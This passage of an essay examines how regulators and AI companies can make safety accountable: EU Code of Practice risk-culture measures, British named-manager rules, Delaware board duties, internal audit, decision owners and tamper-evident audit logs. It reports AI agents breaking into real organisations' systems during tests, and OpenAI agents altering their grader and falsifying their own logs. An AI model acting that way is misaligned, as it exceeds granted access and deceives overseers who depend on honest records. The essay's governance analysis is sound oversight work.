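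This method gets closer to Schein's hidden assumptions than a questionnaire can. An AI regulator using it could attend the meeting where managers discuss the 66% and 73% scores, instead of reading about it in a safety report. But directors may behave better with a supervisor in the room, and two psychologists may interpret the same silence differently. A fine for having a domineering chair would be hard to defend in court, so the method depends heavily on persuasion.

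Most published accounts of the Dutch programme come from the supervisors themselves and do not compare the firms they examined with similar firms they did not. ING agreed to pay €775 million in 2018 and ABN AMRO €480 million in 2021 because they had failed for years to prevent money laundering, and much of this happened while the programme was running. These cases are not a fair test of the programme, because supervisors examine only some topics at some firms, but they show that it did not prevent serious lapses at Dutch banks.

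In 2018 Australia's banking regulator made Commonwealth Bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital, after an inquiry commissioned by the regulator concluded that years of profit had made the bank complacent about non-financial risks. The regulator released half of the capital in 2020, after the bank made progress on an agreed plan, and the rest in 2022. The requirement gave the bank a strong reason to finish the plan, and an outside firm checked its progress. The regulator could verify that the bank had carried out the plan's measures, but a change in the underlying habits is harder to confirm.

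Credit Suisse received many warnings but faced too few consequences. The bank lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when the investment firm Archegos collapsed, and lawyers who investigated for its board described a "lackadaisical" attitude to risk. In March 2023, after customers had withdrawn huge sums, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, published a review of its own supervision that December. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA conducted 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. It had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012.

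FINMA concluded that it had reached the limits of its legal powers. It could not impose fines, and it asked for the power to do so, more freedom to publish its proceedings, and rules that tie responsibilities to named senior managers. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 mainly blamed the bank's own leaders, but it also criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements in 2017, so FINMA had not fully used the powers it had. Whether the problem was missing powers or unused ones, FINMA knew a great deal about the bank's weaknesses. A regulator that could read every internal message at an AI company might still fail in the same way if the company could treat each finding as one more item to close.

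### Compliance on paper, and how courts come to accept it

Studies of compliance programmes also suggest that requiring a company to have one is not enough. In 2002 Marie McKendall and colleagues compared the ethics programmes of American companies with their records of workplace safety violations, and found no sign that the programmes reduced violations. In 1999 Linda Treviño and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies. Employees reported less misconduct where they thought that leaders cared about ethics and that the company treated people fairly. The results were worse where they thought the programme existed mainly to protect top managers from blame. Both studies are correlational, and seeing misconduct may itself make employees cynical about the programme.

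Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites subject to clean-air law between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police themselves. They reported in 2010 that sites were more likely to keep such promises where regulators inspected heavily, and that sites with poor compliance records were less likely to keep them. Peer pressure had the same limits at Peach Bottom, so voluntary commitments by AI companies would probably not replace inspection either.

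The sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied American employment law, offered an explanation of how symbolic compliance arises and why courts may fail to notice it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it, so employers could not be sure what compliance required. They responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to one another until they became normal. Judges then increasingly treated these measures as evidence that an employer had complied, often without asking whether they worked. The companies the law was meant to control therefore helped decide what it meant, and an employee could lose a case because the employer had a complaints procedure, even if that procedure never upheld complaints.

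Edelman did not think that such structures were always empty, and some do seem to help. In 2006 Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined three decades of data from 708 American workplaces. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Employers who made a person or committee responsible for progress saw broader gains. The employers chose their own measures, so those who assigned responsibility may already have been more committed. Still, the result suggests that a regulator should pay more attention to who is responsible for progress than to who has attended training.

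### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models) to assess and reduce the risks they create, but it does not require them to have a good culture. The EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, adds a commitment to a good culture in Commitment 8 of its safety chapter, which is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

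Measure 8.1 asks a company to define responsibilities at every level. It divides them into four roles and presumes that a company has met the measure if it assigns them as follows:

| Role | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | Oversees how the company manages systemic risk |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them | Manage the risks their work creates and respond to serious incidents |
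| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Supports and monitors risk management, including risk assessments |
| Assurance | For example, a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Tells the board or independent body whether the system is adequate |

The measure separates ownership from monitoring, a separation that Robert Lund lacked at Thiokol. But it does not give the chief risk officer the power to stop a launch, and smaller companies may use simpler arrangements, such as one board member in place of a committee.

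Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these roles. Computing power matters because evaluators who have to wait behind product teams for chips may not finish a larger test before the launch. But the measure sets no minimum, so a company and a regulator could disagree for a long time about what is "appropriate".

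Measure 8.3 says that companies "will promote a healthy risk culture" and make sure that those responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. It gives seven indicators, but presents them as "examples" joined by "and/or", so a company has no duty to satisfy any particular one. Unlike Measure 8.1, it does not set out steps that would create a presumption of compliance. This makes it harder both for a company to claim success by completing a list and for a regulator to prove that the company has failed.

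Published frameworks are a poor guide to whether companies do any of this. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared companies' policies with the code and found no reference to internal reporting or protection against retaliation in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI's framework named no oversight body. The companies may have had such arrangements without describing them there, and may have revised the documents since. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted an outline for safety frameworks that includes a heading for promoting a healthy risk culture. The heading helps companies remember the subject, but a company could write a good paragraph under it without having such a culture.

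### Satisfying the seven indicators without changing

The table applies Edelman's idea to each indicator. The second column describes how a company could meet the indicator, at least on paper, without changing its decisions. The third suggests evidence that would be harder to stage.

| Indicator | How a company could meet it without changing | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | The chief executive records a video about it | Which launches the chief executive has delayed for safety |
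| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Managers invite objections once they have fixed the launch date | Whether an objection has ever changed a decision |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Safety staff get their own department, but hold shares that gain value with each successful launch | Their pay and shares, and who sets their budget |
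| Anonymous surveys find that staff feel able to raise concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Managers brief staff on the answers a week before | Response rates and results for each team |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Staff report many trivial problems, which managers quickly close | A sample of serious reports, followed to the end |
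| The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | An automatic email includes a link | Whether randomly chosen staff can explain the policy |
| The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks | Nobody dares to contact the authorities, so nobody suffers for it | What happened to the careers of people who raised concerns |

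The annual reminder is the easiest requirement to meet, since the company can send it without anyone reading it. The survey is better because it collects staff opinions rather than managers' accounts of what they have done, though it has the usual weaknesses of climate surveys. Reports that lead to action are probably the best evidence on the list, because to fake them a company would have to invent serious problems and spend money solving them.

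A company with a good culture could also do badly in an inspection. In a team of 20 people who openly argue about risks over lunch, the official reporting channel might stay empty. An inspector who counted reports would rate that team's company below one where staff file hundreds because they cannot get their managers to listen. The drafters therefore had good reason to offer examples instead of a checklist, but with examples somebody has to interpret the evidence, as the Dutch supervisors do.

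Symbolic measures can also come to have real effects. Once a chief executive has told the whole company in a video that anyone may challenge a launch, an engineer can quote those words at an awkward meeting. Keeping the promise then requires the company to give something up, so an inspector would learn more from that meeting than from the video.

### What the AI Office has enforced

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so if they provide models with systemic risk in the EU, they have to show compliance with the Act in another way. The safety chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be about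 5 to 15 of them. The chapter's Commitment 8 therefore has little practical effect for many of the signatories.

The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains. A company with a worldwide annual turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, because the maximum fine is 3% of that turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while FINMA had no comparable power to fine Credit Suisse.

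The office seems understaffed for its task. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's drafters had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit. Dutch-style examinations take experienced staff many days at each firm, and few people understand both boardroom behaviour and frontier AI.

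On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered protection against model theft, the access companies give outside evaluators, how companies respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not mention culture. How a company responds to outside recommendations reveals something about its culture, but the Commission has not publicly taken any action under Measure 8.3.

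It has since concentrated on the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission requested further information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations.

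Bloomberg's sources said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, though a spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation could examine culture indirectly, for instance by asking why OpenAI's engineers took two months to understand the unauthorised traffic and whether anyone had felt too rushed to follow it up.

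The companies may reply that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. If it does not, the AI Office will have little authority over the early, internal decisions where a company's culture matters most.

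## Does making a named person answerable change decisions?

An investigator who asks a frontier AI company who was responsible for a model may get a list of several hundred names. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 credited more than 200 people. A similar model might help somebody make a poison even though everyone who worked on it did a reasonable job. Nobody would have caused the harm alone. The data team could have removed more chemistry papers, the evaluators could have tried more prompts, and the engineers could have built a stricter filter. The executive who approved the release would have relied on reports from all of them.

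The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, when writing about governments, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. Sometimes outsiders cannot find out who did what, and better records would help. In other cases they know who did what but find that nobody did anything bad enough to deserve a penalty. Naming an owner avoids this difficulty by making one person responsible before anything has happened, in the hope that this person will take more care.

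### When accountability improves judgement

Psychologists have tested whether people think better when they expect to explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability could reduce bias, increase it or make no difference. People were most likely to think hard and criticise their own reasoning if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to an audience that met five conditions:

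- They did not know its views.
- It cared about accuracy.
- It cared how they reached their judgement, more than about any particular result.
- It was reasonably well informed.
- It had a legitimate reason to ask.

The timing of accountability matters because people who have already committed themselves tend to use the extra thought to defend what they did. When people know what their audience thinks, the easiest course is to agree. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead managers to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate. A release manager at an AI company usually knows that the chief executive wants to launch, so answering only to the chief executive might make the manager's judgement worse.

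Thinking harder does not always improve decisions. In 1989 Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, which weakened the influence of useful evidence. Hall (2015) cites other studies that link accountability to age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

Judging people on their process has usually worked better than judging them on outcomes, partly because outcomes depend on luck. If a reckless launch has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, 49 out of 50 reckless managers will get results as good as careful ones. Pressure for results can also make people anxious and unwilling to abandon a failing plan. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people who had to answer for results were more likely to keep putting money into a poor earlier choice. A research leader who has spent a fortune on a training run might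 feel the same pressure to continue when a worrying sign appears.

Most of these experiments lasted a single session and used problems with known answers. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a longer test, in which 1,850 volunteers spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning or both. People who answered for their reasoning received a monthly score, based half on activity, such as how often they updated their forecasts, and half on how useful other forecasters found their written explanations.

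The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and measured the squared error, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a confident wrong one. The group accountable for accuracy scored 0.277, the group accountable for reasoning scored 0.330, and the group accountable for both scored 0.297. On a yes-or-no question, the best score is roughly equivalent to giving the correct answer a 63% chance, and the worst to giving it 59%. But the explanations written by people accountable for their reasoning did more to improve other people's forecasts.

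Chang and colleagues acknowledge that critics could say they tested an unfairly weak version of process accountability. The forecasters also learned the outcome of a question about three times a month, while someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model may never get such feedback. An AI company could therefore judge release decisions by the process used to make them, and score staff on smaller predictions that can soon be checked, such as how many ways around a safeguard users will find in the first month.

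### Named managers in British banks

The largest real-world test of named responsibility is in British finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere," it wrote in 2013. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016 for banks and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

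Two regulators run the Senior Managers and Certification Regime: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), each firm assigns functions such as chief executive, head of finance and chair of the risk committee to particular people, whom a regulator must approve. Named managers must also take responsibility for matters that departments might otherwise leave to each other, including the firm's culture and its approach to whistleblowing.

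Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm sets out its management arrangements in a single map, which makes gaps easier to spot. The regulators can act against managers who fail to take "reasonable steps" to control the business they are responsible for. This standard concerns what a manager did, so it allows for honest mistakes and bad luck. Under the certification part of the regime, the firm itself must certify each year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

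In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms reported that the regime had changed behaviour for the better. But these were regulated firms answering their regulator, and the PRA itself advised caution. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than a tenth of the institutions under the regime. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because the employees were not judging themselves. However, there were no similar British banks outside the regime for comparison, so something else may have caused the rise.

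The regime has clearly changed how supervisors work. When the PRA finds an important risk at a bank, it increasingly asks which senior manager will deal with it, and about 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Firms reported nearly 400 incidents between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut somebody's bonus, but the PRA could not show that the regime had added to the cuts.

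Few senior managers have faced formal penalties. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reports that the FCA had opened 68 investigations since 2017 and closed 35, but only two people had received final notices. FCA figures show 12 new investigations of senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and only one in most of 2024. The law firm Ashurst counted seven between November 2024 and July 2025. When the PRA fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, it was only the third time either regulator had successfully enforced the conduct rules against a senior manager, according to JD Supra.

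The probability of a fine, *q* in the two-firm game, looks very low, but the regime has not necessarily failed. The PRA uses it mainly for supervision, and an investigation can burden a manager for years even if it ends without a penalty. Fines may be rare because managers have become more careful, but they would also be rare if regulators found cases too hard to prove.

One of the successful cases arose after the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system in 2018 and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check a supplier's assurances that it was ready. An AI executive could make the same mistake by accepting a contractor's word that a test environment has no internet connection.

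The British government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes removing the certification rules from statute and letting firms simply notify regulators of some senior appointments. Named senior managers would keep their duty to take reasonable steps. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that the bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords. After ten years, the government and most of the firms it consulted want to keep naming people at the top. Many firms see little value in issuing certificates to everyone below them, and several complained that the certificate had become a formality.

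An AI company could draw up a similar map on its own, making one executive responsible for model security, another for evaluations and another for releases. But the British map has force because regulators can refuse to approve people and can ban them from the industry. Nobody needs a regulator's approval to run an AI company. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* puts Hunter's fine at about £119,000, and a fine of that size would mean little to an executive with shares worth many millions.

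### The duty of American directors

American company law puts pressure on the board instead. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The duty goes back to the Caremark case of 1996. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to them, or if they set one up and consciously ignore its reports. Carelessness alone does not breach the duty, so courts dismissed most early claims.

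In 2015 a listeria outbreak in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim go ahead. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and held that the managers' compliance with food regulations did not show that the board had overseen safety.

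A Delaware judge applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Shareholders alleged that before the 737 MAX crashes the board had no aircraft safety committee and did not regularly discuss safety, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the claim proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid Boeing the full amount, so the directors lost some reputation but none of their own money. Neither court held a trial on whether the directors had breached their duty.

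Anthropic and the main OpenAI company are both Delaware corporations, and controlling dangerous models is at least as central to their business as clean equipment is to an ice-cream maker's. If either board received no regular reports on catastrophic risk, or ignored clear warnings, its directors could face a similar claim. Under a 2023 ruling involving McDonald's, senior officers also owe a duty of oversight, usually within their own areas, so a head of safety who hid a serious warning from the board might be liable too.

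However, the duty has gaps. Delaware courts have mostly applied it to directors who ignored legal compliance, and have been reluctant to punish directors for lawful business risks. California narrowed this gap in 2025 with a law that requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A board that let managers ignore the framework would now be tolerating a breach of law, although the company could weaken the framework first. The lawsuits also recover the company's losses, not the public's, and shareholders may be slow to sue over risks that are making them money. Finally, Delaware law does not govern every AI company. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024.

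### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Directors depend on managers for most of what they know, and the managers may prefer not to tell them that a safety measure has stopped working. Many banks and other large companies try to solve this with a system called the three lines of defence. At an AI company, the first line would be the researchers and product managers who create risks, and they would have to manage those risks. The second would be a risk team that advises and challenges the first. The third would be internal auditors, who check whether the arrangement works and report directly to the board. The EU Code of Practice assigns responsibilities in much the same way.

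In a 2023 paper later published as *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that these companies need internal auditors because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and harm is hard to prevent once a model is in use. Internal auditors could find safety practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and provide a contact point for whistleblowers. For example, they might compare ten launches with the company's policy and find that evaluators had skipped a required test in three. A safety team would be less likely to report this, because it would be criticising its own work.

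Schuett accepts that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it and that its value depends on the auditors' ability. An auditor who cannot tell a good evaluation from a bad one can only confirm that it took place. There is also little direct evidence that the three lines model makes companies safer. The parliamentary commission that called for named bankers to be answerable thought the model had given banks a false sense of security, blurred responsibilities and left risk and audit staff without the standing to challenge the people making money. Each added line also spreads responsibility across more people, who may assume that another line will catch the problem.

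### A named owner for every consequential decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every consequential decision an owner, who must be a person with defined authority rather than a committee or a job title. The owner's name goes into a decision record before anyone acts. The public could read a summary that identifies the owner. Only an independent supervisor would hold the names of people who objected, so that junior staff could object without being punished for it. A company could start doing this without waiting for a law or for its rivals.

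Rosenbacke and colleagues attach several conditions to the rule. It must cover decisions made long before a release, such as which incidents count as minor. The owner must be senior enough that naming them matters, and the company must not be able to erase the record of who was responsible by replacing that person. Whoever challenges the decision should not depend on it for pay or promotion. After a serious failure, a public review should examine both the decision and the conditions in which the owner made it. They warn against judging the owner on results alone, which could lead owners to act like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

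The proposal fits some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions well, because the owner knows about the duty in advance and the reviewers look at the process. It does less to stop owners from guessing what their audience wants. If an owner expects questions mainly from a chief executive who favours the launch, being named may only lead the owner to write a better case for launching. The public sees only a summary and so is not a well-informed audience, which means much depends on the supervisor who reads the full record.

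Naming a person for every decision could also achieve little if each person has too many to consider carefully. If ten executives shared 300 decisions before a release, each would own 30 and could examine them properly over several months. If the company counted 3,000 decisions as consequential, each executive would own 300 and would probably sign most of them unread.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal at an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervisors, but they chose the examples themselves, and listing them cannot show how much any of them improved decisions. They also write that signing for decisions has not slowed surgeons, pilots, auditors or judges, but they give no measurements. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in companies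 adopting the idea. The four acknowledge that a complex failure will not always trace back to one person, even with a good record.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming someone can also make accountability worse. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the reputation of the technology and the company that made it.

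In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US investigators named her inattention as the main cause but also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and its software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She neglected her job, but Uber had given one person a tedious task that people are known to do badly.

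Kroll and colleagues think many current AI safety methods similarly shift responsibility onto front-line developers and the people who use the products. An AI company could do this to an engineer who watches hundreds of automated agents at night. British regulators face the same difficulty with senior bankers. According to Simmons & Simmons' summary, the Mills Review, a 2026 report on AI in retail finance, found that the senior managers regime comes under strain when an AI system acts within set limits and humans only monitor it. It may still be clear which manager is accountable, but that manager may struggle to show meaningful control over the system.

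A company can make a senior person answerable for decisions that other people control. When the criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed pharmaceutical executives for a book published in 1984, he learned that some companies had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail", who took the risk of prosecution for a few years and was then rewarded with a safer post. An AI company could do much the same by appointing a head of safety whose name appears on every release, while the product managers keep control of the budget and the launch date.

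In the invented launch case, suppose the company had named its head of evaluations as the owner of biological risk, but had let her only advise the release manager. If she learned about the 73% score on Wednesday night, she could write a worried memo and the launch would still go ahead on Thursday. After an accident, the record would show her name beside the risk. A company can avoid treating its named owners this way if it meets these conditions:

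- **Authority.** The owner can refuse or delay the decision, and not merely advise against it.
- **Information.** Bad results reach the owner directly and early, without passing through people who would rather not report them.
- **Time and staff.** The owner has enough of both to check the evidence, including assurances from suppliers and other teams.
- **A fair standard.** Reviewers ask what a reasonable person could have known and done at the time, and whether the system allowed a human to control it at all.
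- **Shared consequences.** The company and the executives who set the budget, the deadline and the owner's powers remain accountable too.

Some systems act too quickly for anyone to meet these conditions while the system is running. An engineer cannot fairly be held answerable for each action of an agent that does damage in seconds. The answerable person should be whoever decided to let the agent run with the access it had, because that person had time to refuse.

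## What must an audit trail record to be useful?

If an AI agent damages another company's computers overnight, investigators will want to know what the agent did and who let it run with that much access. The system log, which software writes automatically as events happen, should answer the first question, and the decision record, which people write, should answer the second. An audit trail needs both, because a list of every command the agent issued would not show why anyone had thought it safe to start, and the person named in the decision record might not know what had happened.

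### What the system did

Some tests that Anthropic ran in 2026 show which details a log needs. Claude models had the task of breaking into simulated computers to find a hidden piece of text, and their instructions stated that they had no internet access. In fact they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the models then broke into the real systems of three organisations. An investigator who had only the instructions would have concluded that the tests were sealed off. A log therefore has to include the access a machine really had, along with several other things:

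| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, settings, tools and permissions | Staff may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates |
| Environment | Network connections that were open, as measured | The instructions may be wrong |
| Inputs | Instructions, and anything the system read from files or websites | A web page may have misled the system |
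| Actions | Every command, message and file change, with its result | These are the events to reconstruct |
| Time and order | A reliable clock and a running number | A missing number reveals a gap |
| Explanations | Whatever the model wrote about its reasons | They may help, but they may also be wrong |
| People | Who started the run, who approved or stopped anything, and when | This leads to the decision record |

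An audit trail should record a model's explanations in a separate field, because they are closer to testimony than to measurement. In July Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets while believing the targets were part of the exercise. It based this on the models' repeated written statements. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had edited the transcript of one model, Claude Mythos 5, to make it clearer that the systems were real, but this did not meaningfully change its behaviour. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

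### What people decided

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record that covers five stages of a decision. Suppose the release manager in the invented launch case sets aside the score of 73% and launches the model on Thursday. The table shows two ways of filling in the record. A real record would give names instead of job titles.

| Stage | Entry that completes the form | Entry a reviewer could use |
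|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Biology test complete, 66%, below threshold | An evaluator ran the test twice on Tuesday. It gave 66% with standard settings and 73% with a search tool and more attempts. Either score could be six or seven points out. A larger test would take a week. |
| Challenge | Concerns discussed | On Wednesday morning the evaluator objected in writing that users will have search tools too. The release manager replied that the policy refers to the standard test. |
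| Decider | Launch committee | The release manager approved the launch at 4 p.m. on Wednesday, and had the authority to delay it by a week. |
| Reversibility | Rollback plan in place | The company can withdraw the model from its servers within an hour, but nobody has rehearsed this. It cannot take back answers that users have already received. |
| Outcome | Launched successfully | The larger test finished a week after launch with a score of 72%. Staff added the extra safeguards that evening. |

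Both versions are complete, and the first contains no outright lie, but a board committee reading it would have no reason to ask about a second run. The useful version lets the committee assess a specific argument about whether the policy's threshold was meant for the model alone or for the model with the tools its users would have.

Staff must complete the first four stages before launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about companies that log a real objection only after the decision. Such a record shows that somebody listened, but not that the objection could have changed anything. They also suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider a better measure of control than the number of launches stopped. If a company recorded 300 decisions and 90 challenges, and none of the challenges changed a decision, its judgement might be very good, but one could reasonably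 suspect that its managers treat challenges as a formality.

Good records also create a legal risk for the company, because a court can order it to hand them over. Managers who know this may write with a future judge in mind, or make difficult points by telephone. In 2023 a US judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats relevant to a lawsuit by Epic Games. Many of those chats disappeared after 24 hours by default. A regulator could encourage managers to keep frank records by treating them as evidence in the company's favour, and missing records as evidence against it.

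### Making changes visible

After an accident, someone may want to change the 73 in the record to a 68. Engineers can make this detectable, though not impossible, with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

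In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, entry<sub>i</sub>)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*<sub>i</sub> is the fingerprint stored with entry *i*. A toy version of *H* shows the effect. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The initial fingerprint is zero, and the number 1 stands for approval of the launch.

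| Entry | Original | Fingerprint | After tampering | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Second test | 73 | 35 | 68 | 30 |
| Launch approved | 1 | 46 | 1 | 11 |

The tamperer altered only the second entry, but this also changed the third fingerprint and would change every later one. The toy function is easy to cheat, because an entry of 173 would give the same result as 73. SHA-256, a widely used function, has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible fingerprints.

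Somebody who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and quickly recalculate all the fingerprints after it. The chain protects against this only if an outsider holds a copy of a later fingerprint. A regulator who had received the number 46 on Thursday would notice that the log now ends in 11. Nobody can recover the text from a good fingerprint, so the company can deposit one without revealing its secrets. From 1995 the American company Surety printed a weekly fingerprint of its customers' records in the classified advertisements of The New York Times, so a forger would also have had to alter the copies of the newspaper kept in libraries.

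The company has to deposit fingerprints often enough. The launch case ran from Tuesday to Thursday, so with weekly deposits, a manager could have rewritten all the records of it before the next deposit. Hourly deposits would cost almost nothing and leave much less time to alter the records.

A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones, so if the evaluator types 63 instead of 73, the chain will keep the 63. It also cannot reveal a test or corridor conversation that nobody logged. Even an intact log may be useless if nobody reads it.

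### Who should write the log

Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank in Singapore, also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades. He hid his losses in an account that his superiors in London overlooked. By the time they understood the account in February 1995, he had lost more than £800 million, enough to ruin the bank. Banks had long separated trading from settlement to prevent this, but Barings had not done so in Singapore.

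An AI agent that writes its own log is in Leeson's position. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN panel's finding that OpenAI's agents, while under evaluation in 2026, altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. They conclude that the system watching an agent should write the log, never the agent itself. An agent can falsify its log without anything like a wish to deceive. If training rewards it for appearing to finish its tasks, and it can edit the log, doing so may simply be a way to earn that reward.

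The recorder should sit outside the agent's reach. Network equipment can log each connection the agent opens, and a separate machine can store the logs so that entries can be added but not changed. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that companies should protect the systems that record and display an agent's behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system, and should treat whatever the agent writes as untrusted. Rein thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. This makes it a good time to secure the recorders, before more capable models learn to get around them.

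The same rule makes sense for people. If the release manager writes up the evaluator's objection, the manager may reduce it to "concerns discussed", even in good faith. The evaluator should write the objection, and the manager should be able to answer it but not edit it.

### From flight recorders to legal duties

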